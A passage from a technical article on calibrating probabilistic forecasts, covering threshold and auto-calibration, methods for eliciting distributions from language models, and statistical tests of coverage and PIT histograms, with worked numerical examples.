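*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) defines the reliability gap as the difference between predicted and actual average loss. By its theorem, the gap is zero if and only if the forecasts satisfy strong threshold calibration, which requires a uniform PIT among cases with the same F(t). But the theorem allows the decision to depend on one threshold and the loss on another. If both depend on the same threshold, the user needs only ordinary threshold calibration, by the argument above. The forecaster whose two distributions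 share a lower half satisfies ordinary threshold calibration but not the strong form.

Sahoo and colleagues also simulated 2,500 decision makers with different thresholds and loss functions, using forecasts of hospital stays and of a protein measurement. Correcting the forecasts to be PIT calibrated did not reliably shrink the gap on the protein data, and widened it at some thresholds. Correcting them for strong threshold calibration shrank the gap most on both datasets. When the forecasts were normal distributions, the losses hardly changed, so users mainly gained a better estimate of their losses.

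Planning to a quantile groups the cases differently. Suppose the two-type figures are hours of computing instead of scores, and an unused hour costs $1 while a missing hour costs $9. Each extra hour booked wastes $1 if the job ends sooner and saves $9 if it doesn't. These balance where P(Y ≤ q) = 0.9, so the planner books the 0.9-quantile. The planner books the same time for every job with the same stated quantile, so the quantile has to be right within each of those groups. With the two-type model, 10% of jobs overrun overall, but the planner books 56 hours for type A jobs, which never take more than 40, and 76 hours for type B jobs, one in five of which overrun.

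The overall rate is enough when the forecast error, Y − q, is independent of the stated quantile q. The errors then have the same distribution in every group, and Gneiting and Resin prove that the conditional and unconditional requirements coincide. In the example, the errors depend on q, because they run from −36 to −16 on type A and from −16 to 4 on type B.

### Choosing cases by their forecasts

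Forecasts often determine which cases get attention. A laboratory might run only the training changes with a predicted gain above some minimum, or a trader might bet only when the forecast distribution is narrow. Under auto-calibration, the PIT stays uniform in any subset chosen by looking at the forecast.

To prove this for continuous forecasts, let S be the set of distributions that lead to selection. Auto-calibration makes the PIT uniform among the cases with any given F, so P(F(Y) ≤ u | F) = u. Averaging over the selected cases gives

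P(F(Y) ≤ u | F in S) = E[P(F(Y) ≤ u | F) | F in S] = u.

PIT calibration guarantees calibration only on average over all cases. If a user of the two-type model selects the tasks with a stated median above 50, every selected task is type B and has a PIT value above 0.5.

No condition weaker than auto-calibration protects against every rule that selects cases by their forecasts. If the probability integral transform (PIT) is uniform in every subset chosen by forecast, it is uniform given the forecast distribution F, which for continuous forecasts is equivalent to auto-calibration. Strähl and Ziegel (2015) prove a more general version of this equivalence in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*.

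Strähl and Ziegel's simulations also show that checking the wrong subsets can miss miscalibration. When they sorted the unfocused weather forecaster's cases by the true mean μ, the PIT histograms stayed flat. But when the forecast includes a copy of the true distribution shifted to the right, 69% of outcomes fall below the stated median, and after a left shift only 31% do. A user who picks the highest stated means will pick right shifts more often than left ones, so more than half of the outcomes will fall below the stated median.

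Forecasts used with an arbitrary loss function need to be auto-calibrated for the same reason. If outcomes follow the distribution F whenever the forecaster states F, then the expected loss of each action, computed from F, equals its actual average loss in those cases. The converse also holds. For categorical outcomes, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that predicted losses are correct for all loss functions and decision rules only if the forecasts are auto-calibrated.

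### When candidates compete

If a laboratory runs only the change with the highest predicted gain, its choice depends on the other forecasts too. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. In an example from a textbook by Russell and Norvig, quoted in the essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, several options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with standard deviation 1. The highest of three estimates averages about 0.85, and the highest of 30 about 2.

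These estimates are unbiased given the true values, but they are not auto-calibrated. An auto-calibrated forecaster would adjust high estimates downwards, because they are usually too high. This adjustment removes the problem if the candidates are independent of one another, but may not if they are dependent.

Suppose two variants of an optimizer have the same true gain, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.010 bits per byte. A pilot run of each variant measures the gain with an independent normal error, also with standard deviation 0.010. For each variant, the forecaster states the correct distribution of the true gain given that variant's own pilot, which has a mean of half the pilot result. Both forecasts are auto-calibrated. But if the laboratory always picks the variant with the higher forecast mean, that mean averages 0.0028 bits per byte, while the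 true gain averages 0.

The true gain also falls below the winner's stated median two times in three. If θ is the gain and m is the larger of the two pilot errors, the stated median is (θ + m)/2, and θ is below it exactly when θ is below m. The gain and the two errors are independent draws from the same distribution, so θ is the largest of the three, and therefore above m, one time in three.

The laboratory needs each outcome to follow its forecast given all the forecasts:

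P(Yᵢ ≤ y | F₁, …, Fₖ) = Fᵢ(y) for every candidate i and every y.

Each candidate's PIT is then uniform whatever the forecasts are. The forecasts determine which candidate wins, so the winner's PIT is also uniform. Strähl and Ziegel study this kind of condition, which they call cross-calibration, for several forecasters of a single outcome. Smith and Winkler's remedy follows the same logic by revising each estimate in light of all the estimates. In the optimizer example, a forecaster who used both pilots would state the same distribution for both variants.

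### Whether evaluators have enough data

The main objection to requiring strong conditions is that evaluators cannot check them. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" for real-valued outcomes. Even coarse groups can require a lot of data. Strähl and Ziegel simulated an earlier test of cross-calibration for two forecasters of a yes-or-no event, each choosing one of five probability bands. A forecaster whose bands were correct passed only 11% of the time with 10,000 cases and 85% with a million. This test is unusually harsh because the observed frequency must lie inside the stated band for every combination of bands that occurs, even rare ones. Strähl and Ziegel later developed more powerful tests.

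Trying to enforce the strongest condition with too little data can also make forecasts worse. When Sahoo and colleagues corrected a flexible family of forecasts towards auto-calibration, both the reliability gap and the decision losses grew. They suspect the data contained too few similar forecasts to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem with decision calibration, which requires predicted and actual losses to agree for a chosen set of loss functions and decision rules. A user with K possible actions divides the cases into at most K groups, one for each action, however many different distributions the forecaster states. Within each group, only the average forecast has to match the outcomes. For outcomes in C categories, Zhao and colleagues prove that the data needed to check all decisions with K actions grows only polynomially in K and C, whereas auto-calibration can need exponentially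 many cases in C. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a classifier's probabilities to decide whether to treat skin lesions. The hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss, but the two almost matched after they corrected the classifier for decision calibration.

Checking the numbers for a single known decision takes far fewer tasks. The laboratory that prepares a replacement only when the stated chance of a score above 65 exceeds 50% will prepare none. With 20 tasks of each type, the stated chances predict 7.5 scores above 65, but about 15 will occur. If the stated chances were right and the tasks independent, 15 or more would occur about seven times in 10,000, so 40 tasks are usually enough to expose the error.

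*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds a theoretical reason to accept the narrower test. If forecasts are decision-calibrated, acting as if they were true gives the best worst-case result of any policy based on them. One forecaster can also be decision-calibrated for several decisions at once.

The narrower test guarantees less, however. If the laboratory's forecasts pass it, the predicted total loss is right, and no single action would have been better for a whole group. A different cut-off might still have been better, and ruling that out requires threshold calibration. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) also shows that decision calibration, which covers all possible decisions at once, is computationally inefficient even with two actions, although it needs only a modest amount of data.

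PIT calibration alone gives some protection against large losses, as *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) and *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (2024) point out. If a loss is never negative and rises with the outcome, the stated distribution gives it a probability of at most 1/k of reaching k times its expected value. Losses that large come from the highest outcomes, so they occur only when the PIT is in the top 1/k of its range. If the PIT is uniform, they therefore occur in at most a share 1/k of all cases. But this bound does not apply to each group separately. On type B tasks, the $20,000 loss is 2.67 times the expected $7,500, so the bound is 37.5% of all tasks. The loss occurs on exactly that share, but only on type B tasks, where it occurs 75% of the time.

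An evaluator who knows in advance how the forecasts will be used has a strong case for testing only what that use requires. This applies to selection too. A laboratory that always runs the top tenth of proposed changes can check the PIT values of past top tenths, although 300 past forecasts will supply only 30 such values. A developer who publishes forecasts for unknown users cannot limit the test in this way, and a flat PIT histogram over all forecasts does not show that they are calibrated on the cases those users select by forecast.

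## Getting a full distribution from a language model

The PIT requires a full distribution F, but a language model replies in text, usually with a number or a range. An evaluator can ask the model for an interval or a list of quantiles, sample many answers, read the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or train a small second model on its internal activations. These methods measure different things and can produce different distributions for the same question.

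### Stated intervals and quantiles

The simplest method is to ask for a single range. Qin and Andriushchenko asked each model for a lower value, a median and an upper value at the 90% level. If the interval is central, F is 0.05 at the lower value, 0.5 at the median and 0.95 at the upper value. These three points are enough to measure coverage, but the PIT of an outcome at any other value depends on the shape the evaluator assumes for F.

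*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of asking a model for a full distribution. In each, the model picks a normal, lognormal or beta distribution, then gives either its parameters, five quantiles (0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95), or a mean and standard deviation. Parameters specify the complete distribution F but are easy to get wrong. The first parameter of a lognormal distribution is the logarithm of the median, so a model that answers "30" when its estimate is $30 has given a median of about $10 trillion. Quantiles avoid this problem because they are in the units of the question.

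The request must also make clear what the uncertainty is about. Renda and colleagues wanted the uncertainty about a population average, not the spread between individuals. For a benchmark forecast, an evaluator should ask about the score the system will actually get, including any noise.

### Sampled answers and token probabilities

An evaluator can instead ask for a single number many times and treat the answers as draws from F. The spread of the answers depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely next words. This spread can be far narrower than that of a distribution the model states directly. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), repeated requests to name a travel destination produced the same airport every time at a temperature of 0.2, and at most two airports at a temperature of 1. When the model stated a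 distribution in a single reply, it listed 34 or 35 airports.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005 and asked it for one flip. The model gave heads a probability of 0.678. Yet for five of six common distribution families, it could correctly identify the family and parameters described in the prompt. Larger models did not sample better. The prompt contained the right distribution, so the samples were clearly wrong. In a real forecast nobody knows the right distribution, so the only way to tell whether the stated or the sampled one is better is to check both against outcomes.

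A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. These probabilities describe the same distribution as sampling at temperature 1, without the need to draw samples. If each digit is a token, the probability of the answer 62 is the probability of "6", times the probability of "2" after "6", times the probability of stopping there. Covering every possible answer this way takes many computations, and most providers reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

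Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, simplified the task by using questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. They read the probabilities of the possible exponents from the first token of the reply. For GPT-4o-mini, 90% ranges built from these probabilities contained 85% of the true answers, compared with 63% for the model's stated 90% intervals. These ranges still did worse than the stated intervals on the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range.

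If a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities of its answer depend on that one chain of reasoning. The model might reason differently on another run and reach another number, and sampling whole replies captures that variation.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small model that predicts some property of a larger model from its activations, the numbers the larger model computes as it processes text. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained probes to predict how the language model Llama-2-7B would continue a series of numbers. They sampled 100 answers from the model for each series. The probe predicted seven quantiles of the sampled answers, from 0.025 to 0.975, using only the activations from before the first digit of the answer.

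The training used the pinball loss. For level τ, predicted quantile q and sampled answer y, the loss is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.9, the loss per unit of error is nine times as large when the prediction q is too low as when it is too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 90% of the answers fall below q.

On artificial series, the probes' 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's sampled answers. The figure fell to 82.1% for probes trained on some real datasets and tested on others, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series and tested on real ones. Probes also require access to the model's activations, so they can't be used on models available only through a provider's interface. Each new model needs a new probe.

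These percentages compare the probe with the model's own answers, not with the true next values in the series. If the model's answers are centred correctly but vary less than the outcomes do, a perfect probe's 90% intervals will contain 90% of the answers but a smaller share of the outcomes. Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probes' point predictions with the true next values, and found errors about as large as the model's own. A probe can therefore replace sampling and use less computation, but its distributions need the same checks against outcomes.

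### Why ten perfect samples cover only 82%

Intervals made from a few samples are too narrow even when the samples come from the right distribution. Suppose a model draws ten answers independently from exactly the right continuous distribution, and an evaluator uses the range from the smallest to the largest as an interval. As in the earlier example with nine draws, the outcome is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and here there are eleven. Only the lowest and highest places lie outside the range, so the range contains the outcome with probability 9/11, or about 82%.

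If a model is calibrated, the range from the smallest to the largest of n samples contains the outcome with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so covering 90% of outcomes takes 19 samples. An evaluator who expected 90% coverage from ten samples would wrongly call the model overconfident. With more samples, the evaluator can leave some out at each end. The range from the j-th smallest to the k-th smallest sample covers (k − j)/(n + 1) of outcomes on average, so with 99 samples the range from the 5th to the 95th covers 90%.

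The same argument gives a PIT for sampled forecasts. Let r be the outcome's rank among all n + 1 numbers. If the samples come from the right distribution, every rank is equally likely, as Resin and colleagues note, so

PIT = (r − 1 + U)/(n + 1)

is uniform when U is drawn as for the randomised PIT. An F that gives each of ten samples a probability of one tenth would instead assign a PIT of exactly 0 or 1 to two outcomes in every eleven.

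An evaluator can also ask a model for its 90% interval many times, then take the 0.05-quantile of the lower ends and the 0.95-quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues hypothesize that a model answers each request from only a randomly placed slice of its distribution, which leaves out part of the tails. They prove that the method recovers the 90% interval of the model's full distribution, but only if this hypothesis is true.

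### From stated quantiles to F

Suppose a model states the following quantiles for the 2027 silver deficit, in millions of ounces:

| Level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | −21 | 3 | 20 | 37 | 61 |

**Repairing crossed quantiles.** Quantiles cannot decrease as the level rises. If the model had given 22 as its 0.25-quantile and 20 as its median, no distribution would match its answers. Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, discuss two repairs. Sorting turns the pair into 20 and 22. Isotonic regression, which finds the closest list that never decreases, turns both values into 21, so F jumps from 0.25 to 0.5 there. Ding and colleagues prove that either repair can make quantiles miscalibrated even if they were calibrated at each level. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic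 Forecasting* (2025) instead discards crossed forecasts, which removes the least coherent answers. An evaluator should report how many forecasts needed repair or removal, and also measure coverage at each level on the original numbers.

**Interpolate between the quantiles.** The simplest method, used in *Density forecast transformations* (2024), is to draw straight lines. For an outcome y between neighbouring quantiles qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁ with levels τᵢ and τᵢ₊₁,

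F(y) = τᵢ + (τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ)(y − qᵢ)/(qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ).

Linear interpolation between the median of 20 million ounces and the 75th percentile of 37 million gives a deficit of 30 million ounces a PIT of 0.5 + 0.25 × 10/17 = 0.647. A normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 25, which has almost exactly these quantiles, gives 0.655. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) fits a smooth increasing curve through 23 quantiles, after separating out any single values that carry probability of their own. Any increasing curve through the stated quantiles would put the PIT for the 30-million-ounce deficit between 0.5 and 0.75. The choice of curve therefore doesn't affect a PIT histogram whose bins end at the stated levels.

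**Choosing the tails.** Outside the outermost quantiles, the forecast fixes only the total probability, here 5% on each side. A common solution is to match a standard shape to the two outermost quantiles on each side. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a normal distribution. Its standard deviation is the distance between the two quantiles divided by the distance between the corresponding standard normal quantiles, which is (61 − 37)/(1.645 − 0.674) = 24.7. An exponential tail shrinks by a constant factor over equal distances. The probability of a larger deficit falls from 25% at 37 million ounces to 5% at 61 million, so it falls by another factor of five, to 1%, at 85 million. The table compares four upper tails that pass through the same two quantiles. The Cauchy distribution has very heavy tails.

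| Upper tail | PIT if the deficit is 70 | PIT if the deficit is 90 | Implied 0.99-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 1 | 66 |
| Normal | 0.978 | 0.998 | 78 |
| Exponential | 0.973 | 0.993 | 85 |
| Cauchy | 0.962 | 0.975 | 176 |

Continuing the straight line assigns zero probability to any deficit above 67 million ounces. The extension matters less in *Density forecast transformations*, where the forecasts have 99 quantiles and it affects only the outer 1% on each side. But even a long list of quantiles doesn't determine the shape of the tails. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) shows two approximations to a lognormal forecast that match it at 23 quantiles but differ from it in the tails.

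All four tails give both misses a PIT above 0.95, so a histogram with 20 equal bins looks the same whichever tail the evaluator uses. In a histogram with 100 bins, the last few bars depend on both the model's forecast and the evaluator's choice of tail. An evaluator who cares about one-in-a-hundred outcomes should therefore ask the model for its 0.01- and 0.99-quantiles.

**A log scale suits quantities that vary in magnitude.** Suppose a model's median for a company's sales is 100 units and its 0.95-quantile is 1,000. Interpolating linearly between them gives sales of 300 units a PIT of 0.60, while doing so on a log scale gives 0.71. The log-scale value is usually more plausible when a forecaster thinks in multiples ("ten times as many") instead of differences. Taking logarithms preserves the order of values, so the stated quantiles keep their levels and only the interpolation and tails change.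 *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) trains models to predict 99 quantiles on a log scale and converts them back. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so this method cannot handle the silver forecast, which allows for a surplus.

### Scores with limits and steps

When an outcome has known limits, such as a benchmark score that must fall between 0 and 100, *Probabilistic Forecasting of Regional Net-load with Conditional Extremes and Gridded NWP* (2021) suggests adding the limits as the 0- and 1-quantiles and interpolating as usual. This works well only if the lowest and highest quantile levels the model states are already close to 0 and 1.

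Scores on a benchmark with 50 equally weighted questions also move in steps of two points. Suppose a model states 48, 56, 62, 68 and 76 as its 0.05-, 0.25-, 0.5-, 0.75- and 0.95-quantiles, and the system then answers 35 questions correctly, for a score of 70. Straight-line interpolation gives a continuous curve, which the evaluator has to divide among the possible scores. One way is to give the score 70 all the probability between 69 and 71:

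- At 69, the curve is at 0.75 + 0.20 × 1/8 = 0.775.
- At 71, the curve is at 0.75 + 0.20 × 3/8 = 0.825.

The forecast therefore gives probability 0.775 to scores below 70 and 0.825 to scores of 70 or less. The randomised PIT is a random point between these two numbers, such as 0.79.

Another evaluator might read the stated 0.75-quantile as a 75% probability of scoring 68 or less, which moves the whole step down to between 0.75 and 0.80. Both readings are reasonable, so evaluators need to choose one before they see the scores.

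Leaving out the randomisation would bias the result upward, because F(Y) is always the value at the top of the step. If a system has an even chance of answering each question correctly on a five-question test, a perfect forecaster's F(Y) averages 0.62 instead of 0.5. With 50 questions and the forecast above, the average would be only about 0.03 too high.

With random draws, two evaluators with the same data get slightly different histograms. Resin and colleagues list several versions that avoid this. A simple one spreads each case evenly over its step. In a histogram with bins of width 0.1, the score of 70 then adds half a case to the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 and half to the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. The result is the average of all the histograms that random draws could produce. But the spread-out cases no longer behave like independent uniform draws, so standard tests of uniformity still need the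 randomised values.

Double PIT calibration instead keeps F(Y) as it is and compares its distribution with the one it would have if every outcome were drawn from the distribution stated for it. Resin and colleagues show that, for discrete outcomes, a forecaster can satisfy double PIT calibration and fail PIT calibration, or the reverse.

### What to fix in advance

An evaluator who tries several set-ups on the same questions and reports the best one will overstate how well the model is calibrated, because part of its lead is luck. The evaluator should therefore fix these choices before any outcome is known:

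- **Prompt and level.** When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a 90% interval instead of an interval with no stated level, coverage rose from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6.
- **Reasoning effort.** Going from low to high effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.
- **Tools and background information.** Access to a news search helped most models, especially those with openly available weights.
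- **Model version.** Newer versions generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.
- **Sampling and conversion.** This includes the temperature, the number of samples, what to do with invalid answers, and the rules for crossed quantiles, interpolation, tails and steps.

These settings may matter less on other tasks. Renda and colleagues varied the form of the request, the system prompt, and the temperature or reasoning effort for two models, and found no consequential effect on accuracy or calibration. But their benchmark has 178 questions, compared with 1,000 in Qin and Andriushchenko's, so a change of a few percentage points in coverage would be harder to detect.

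## Testing coverage, quantile levels and the PIT

Once the outcomes are known, an evaluator can count misses, compare the hit rate at each quantile level with its target, draw a PIT histogram and test it for uniformity. The limits below assume that outcomes are independent and that the data are tested only once. They apply to all forecasts pooled, so they check only unconditional calibration.

Suppose a model states the 0.05-, 0.25-, 0.5-, 0.75- and 0.95-quantiles for each of 100 benchmark scores. The 90% interval for each score runs from the 0.05-quantile to the 0.95-quantile. Of the 100 scores, 12 fall below their intervals and 2 fall above them.

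### Counting misses on each side

Coverage is 86%. If the intervals are right, the number of misses M has a binomial distribution:

P(M = k) = C(100, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 100. Adding these probabilities from 14 upwards gives 0.124. Too few misses would also count against the model, so the exact two-sided test doubles this figure, for a p-value of 0.25. At the usual 5% level the test rejects only if there are 4 or fewer misses, or 17 or more.

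Testing the misses on each side separately gives a different result. Each side should have about 5 misses. The probability of 12 or more on the low side is 0.0043, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.009. Even after halving the 5% level to allow for testing two sides, this is strong evidence that the lower ends of the intervals are too high.

Passing the coverage test is also weak evidence that coverage is right. With 86 hits in 100, the exact 95% confidence interval for the model's long-run coverage runs from about 78% to 92%.

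If a model states only a 90% interval, these counts exhaust what the PIT can show. The histogram has just three bins, divided at 0.05 and 0.95, with expected shares of 5%, 90% and 5%. Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares the observed counts O with the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E = (12 − 5)²/5 + (86 − 90)²/90 + (2 − 5)²/5 = 11.8.

With three bins the statistic has two degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.0028. The chi-squared approximation is less accurate when some expected counts are small. For such cases, *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) recommends a correction by Nass, which here raises the p-value only to 0.0035.

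### Hit rates at every quantile level

The next step is to count the outcomes at or below each stated quantile and plot the shares against their levels. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal. In the example they all lie above it:

| Quantile level | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected scores at or below | 5 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 95 |
| Observed | 12 | 38 | 65 | 85 | 98 |
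| Exact two-sided p-value | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.24 |

The forecasts are too high throughout. The coverage of the central 50% interval does not show this, because the interval contains 85 − 38 = 47 scores, close to the expected 50.

Testing many levels at once increases the risk of a false alarm. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, puts the risk at roughly 40% for ten independent tests at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with the five levels here it rejects only those with a p-value of 0.01 or less, which is three of them. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold, and rejects four levels. The two corrections always agree on whether any level is wrong, because both compare the smallest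 p-value with the same threshold.

Both are conservative here because tests at neighbouring levels share most of their hits. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari, 2021) uses simulation to allow for this overlap. Säilynoja and colleagues draw many sets of n uniform values and find binomial limits just wide enough for 95% of the sets to stay inside at every level. The evaluator draws these limits as a band around the diagonal and rejects the forecasts if the plotted curve leaves the band. With large samples the band is so narrow that Säilynoja and colleagues plot the curve minus the diagonal instead.

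Kratz and colleagues simulated tests of banks' loss forecasts, where the usual check counts how often losses exceed one high quantile. Tests at four or more quantile levels were much better at detecting wrong loss models than tests at one level.

### Reading the PIT histogram

A PIT histogram shows the same information as the hit rates, but as the share of outcomes between levels. The table gives these shares for standard normal outcomes (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and normal forecasts that are mostly wrong.

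| Forecast | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Standard deviation 2 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Mean 0.5 too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | Slopes down to the right |
| Mean 1 too high on half the cases, 1 too low on the rest | 20% | 12% | 20% | U |

A U-shaped PIT histogram usually means that the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump-shaped one usually means that they are too wide. If forecasts are too high, outcomes land low in the stated distributions, so F(Y) is small and the histogram slopes down from left to right. Forecasts that are too low produce the opposite slope.

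Errors in the forecast means can produce a U-shaped PIT histogram even when the stated spread is exactly right for each case, as in the last row of the table. Widening every forecast would improve the histogram, but correcting the means would give sharper forecasts.

Random variation can also make a PIT histogram look uneven. With 100 cases and ten bins, each bar is expected to contain 10 cases, and any count from 5 to 16 is within its 95% limits. Even with a perfect forecaster, about a third of samples have at least one bar outside those limits. The result also depends on the number of bins. Säilynoja and colleagues plotted the same 250 values with 20 bins and with 50, and all the bars stayed within their limits only with 20. The review *Forecasting* (2020) advises increasing the number of bins in proportion to the number of cases.

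For a list of quantiles, the natural bins end at the stated levels. In the example, their expected shares are 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5%. Because the bins differ in width, the evaluator should divide each bar's count by the width of its bin before judging the shape.

### What each uniformity test is sensitive to

**The chi-squared test** applies the formula above to any set of bins. The six bins in the example contain 12, 26, 27, 20, 13 and 2 scores, which gives χ² = 17.0. The 5% limit for five degrees of freedom is 11.1, so the test rejects calibration. The test needs no interpolation between quantiles and can detect a hump, a U or several peaks. But it ignores the order of the bins, so a steady slope scores no higher than the same bins shuffled. This makes it relatively weak at detecting small, consistent biases.

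**The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** uses the largest vertical gap between the hit-rate curve and the diagonal:

D = max over u of |Ĝ(u) − u|,

where Ĝ(u) is the share of PIT values at or below u. For n cases the 5% limit is about √(ln 40/(2n)), or 0.136 for n = 100. The gap at the median in the example is already 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, so this test also rejects.

The test adds up errors in the same direction, so it is good at finding slopes. It is poor at finding errors in the tails, as Säilynoja and colleagues and *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) point out. With 100 cases, 18 outcomes could fall below the 0.05-quantile without the gap there reaching the test's limit, whereas a binomial test of that quantile rejects at 11.

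The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can also miss serious errors of spread. In the earlier simulation, forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.75 instead of 1, so 90% intervals covered only 78% of outcomes. With 100 cases, the exact binomial test rejects these forecasts about nine times in ten. Yet the largest gap between the true hit-rate curve and the diagonal is only 0.069, half the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit for that many cases. The limit falls to 0.069 only with almost 390 cases.

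Valentin increases the test's power against errors of spread by folding the PIT at its midpoint, which gives V = |2F(Y) − 1|. An outcome lies inside the central interval that the forecast gives probability c exactly when V is at most c, so the test checks the coverage of central intervals at every level. The gap for the forecasts with standard deviation 0.75 doubles to 0.138.

Folding can hide bias, however. Suppose the share of PIT values at or below u is u + c·u(1 − u), for some constant c between −1 and 1. The histogram then has a straight slope. But the term c·u(1 − u) is the same at u = a and u = 1 − a, so it cancels, and the central interval between those levels contains exactly 1 − 2a of the outcomes. Tests of central coverage therefore cannot detect this bias, however much data they use. Valentin accepts that a one-sided version of the test will miss some bias, because it is meant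 for safety checks that should reject only overconfident forecasts. An evaluator who also cares about bias should test the unfolded PIT.

**The Anderson-Darling test** averages the squared gaps and gives more weight to those near 0 and 1:

A² = n ∫ (Ĝ(u) − u)²/(u(1 − u)) du, for u from 0 to 1.

The 5% critical value of the Anderson–Darling statistic, A², is about 2.49. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) notes that the test's extra weight on the tails makes it more sensitive to miscalibration there. For language models, this sensitivity is also a weakness, because a single outcome beyond the end of a curve with straight-line tails makes A² infinite. With other tails, A² is finite but still depends partly on which tails the evaluator chose.

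Comparisons of power support this division of labour. In the simulations in *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026), Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Anderson-Darling both had good power against slopes. Anderson-Darling did better against U shapes. Neither did well against humps, though Kolmogorov-Smirnov was the better of the two. Newer tests can do better on particular shapes, but *A powerful goodness-of-fit test using the probability integral transform of order statistics* (2025) found little difference between its new test and the older ones on nearly uniform data, where all had average power between 0.28 and 0.34.

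A chi-squared test with bins divided at the stated levels is a sensible default for the short lists of quantiles that language models usually state. Hit rates should be reported beside it to show the direction of any error. The evaluator should choose the test in advance, along with the prompt and the conversion rules.

### When the 90% level deceives

Suppose outcomes are standard normal, and a model always states a normal distribution with the correct mean of 0. It states a standard deviation of 0.5 for 24% of outcomes and 2 for the other 76%. Its 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes, even though its stated standard deviation is always wrong.

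To see why, note that the 90% interval reaches 1.645 stated standard deviations on either side of 0. The narrow intervals run from −0.82 to 0.82 and contain 58.9% of outcomes. The wide ones run from −3.29 to 3.29 and contain 99.9%. Overall coverage is

0.24 × 58.9% + 0.76 × 99.9% = 90.1%.

The same calculation at other levels gives:

| Stated level | Coverage of narrow forecasts | Coverage of wide forecasts | Overall coverage |
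|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26% | 82% | 69% |
| 80% | 48% | 99% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 95% | 67% | 99.99% | 92% |
| 99% | 80% | 100% | 95% |

The model looks underconfident at 50%, calibrated at 90% and overconfident at 99%. Testing only the 90% interval would not detect the error, even with misses counted separately on each side, because about 5% of outcomes fall below the interval and 5% above it. Asking for a 50% interval as well would usually reveal it. With 100 cases, the exact test rejects if 61 or more outcomes fall inside the 50% interval, which happens about 96% of the time.

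In a histogram with 20 bins, the outermost bars each contain 5% of the outcomes, as they should, but the bars next to them contain only 1.7% and the two in the centre about 8% each. With 100 cases, a chi-squared test with ten bins rejects a little over 80% of the time. The largest true gap for the unfolded Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is 0.095, well below its limit of 0.136.

With other mixtures, the errors can cancel at nearly all levels. Wu and Griffin simulated forecasts that switched between too little and too much spread, and the pooled histogram was close to flat. Valentin considers such cancellation the worst failure for safety, because the narrowest forecasts are the least reliable. Detecting it requires tests within groups of similar forecasts.

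### How many cases a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it rejects forecasts that really are miscalibrated. To tell a true coverage p₁ from a target p₀ with 80% power, a two-sided test at the 5% level needs about

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₀ − p₁)]²

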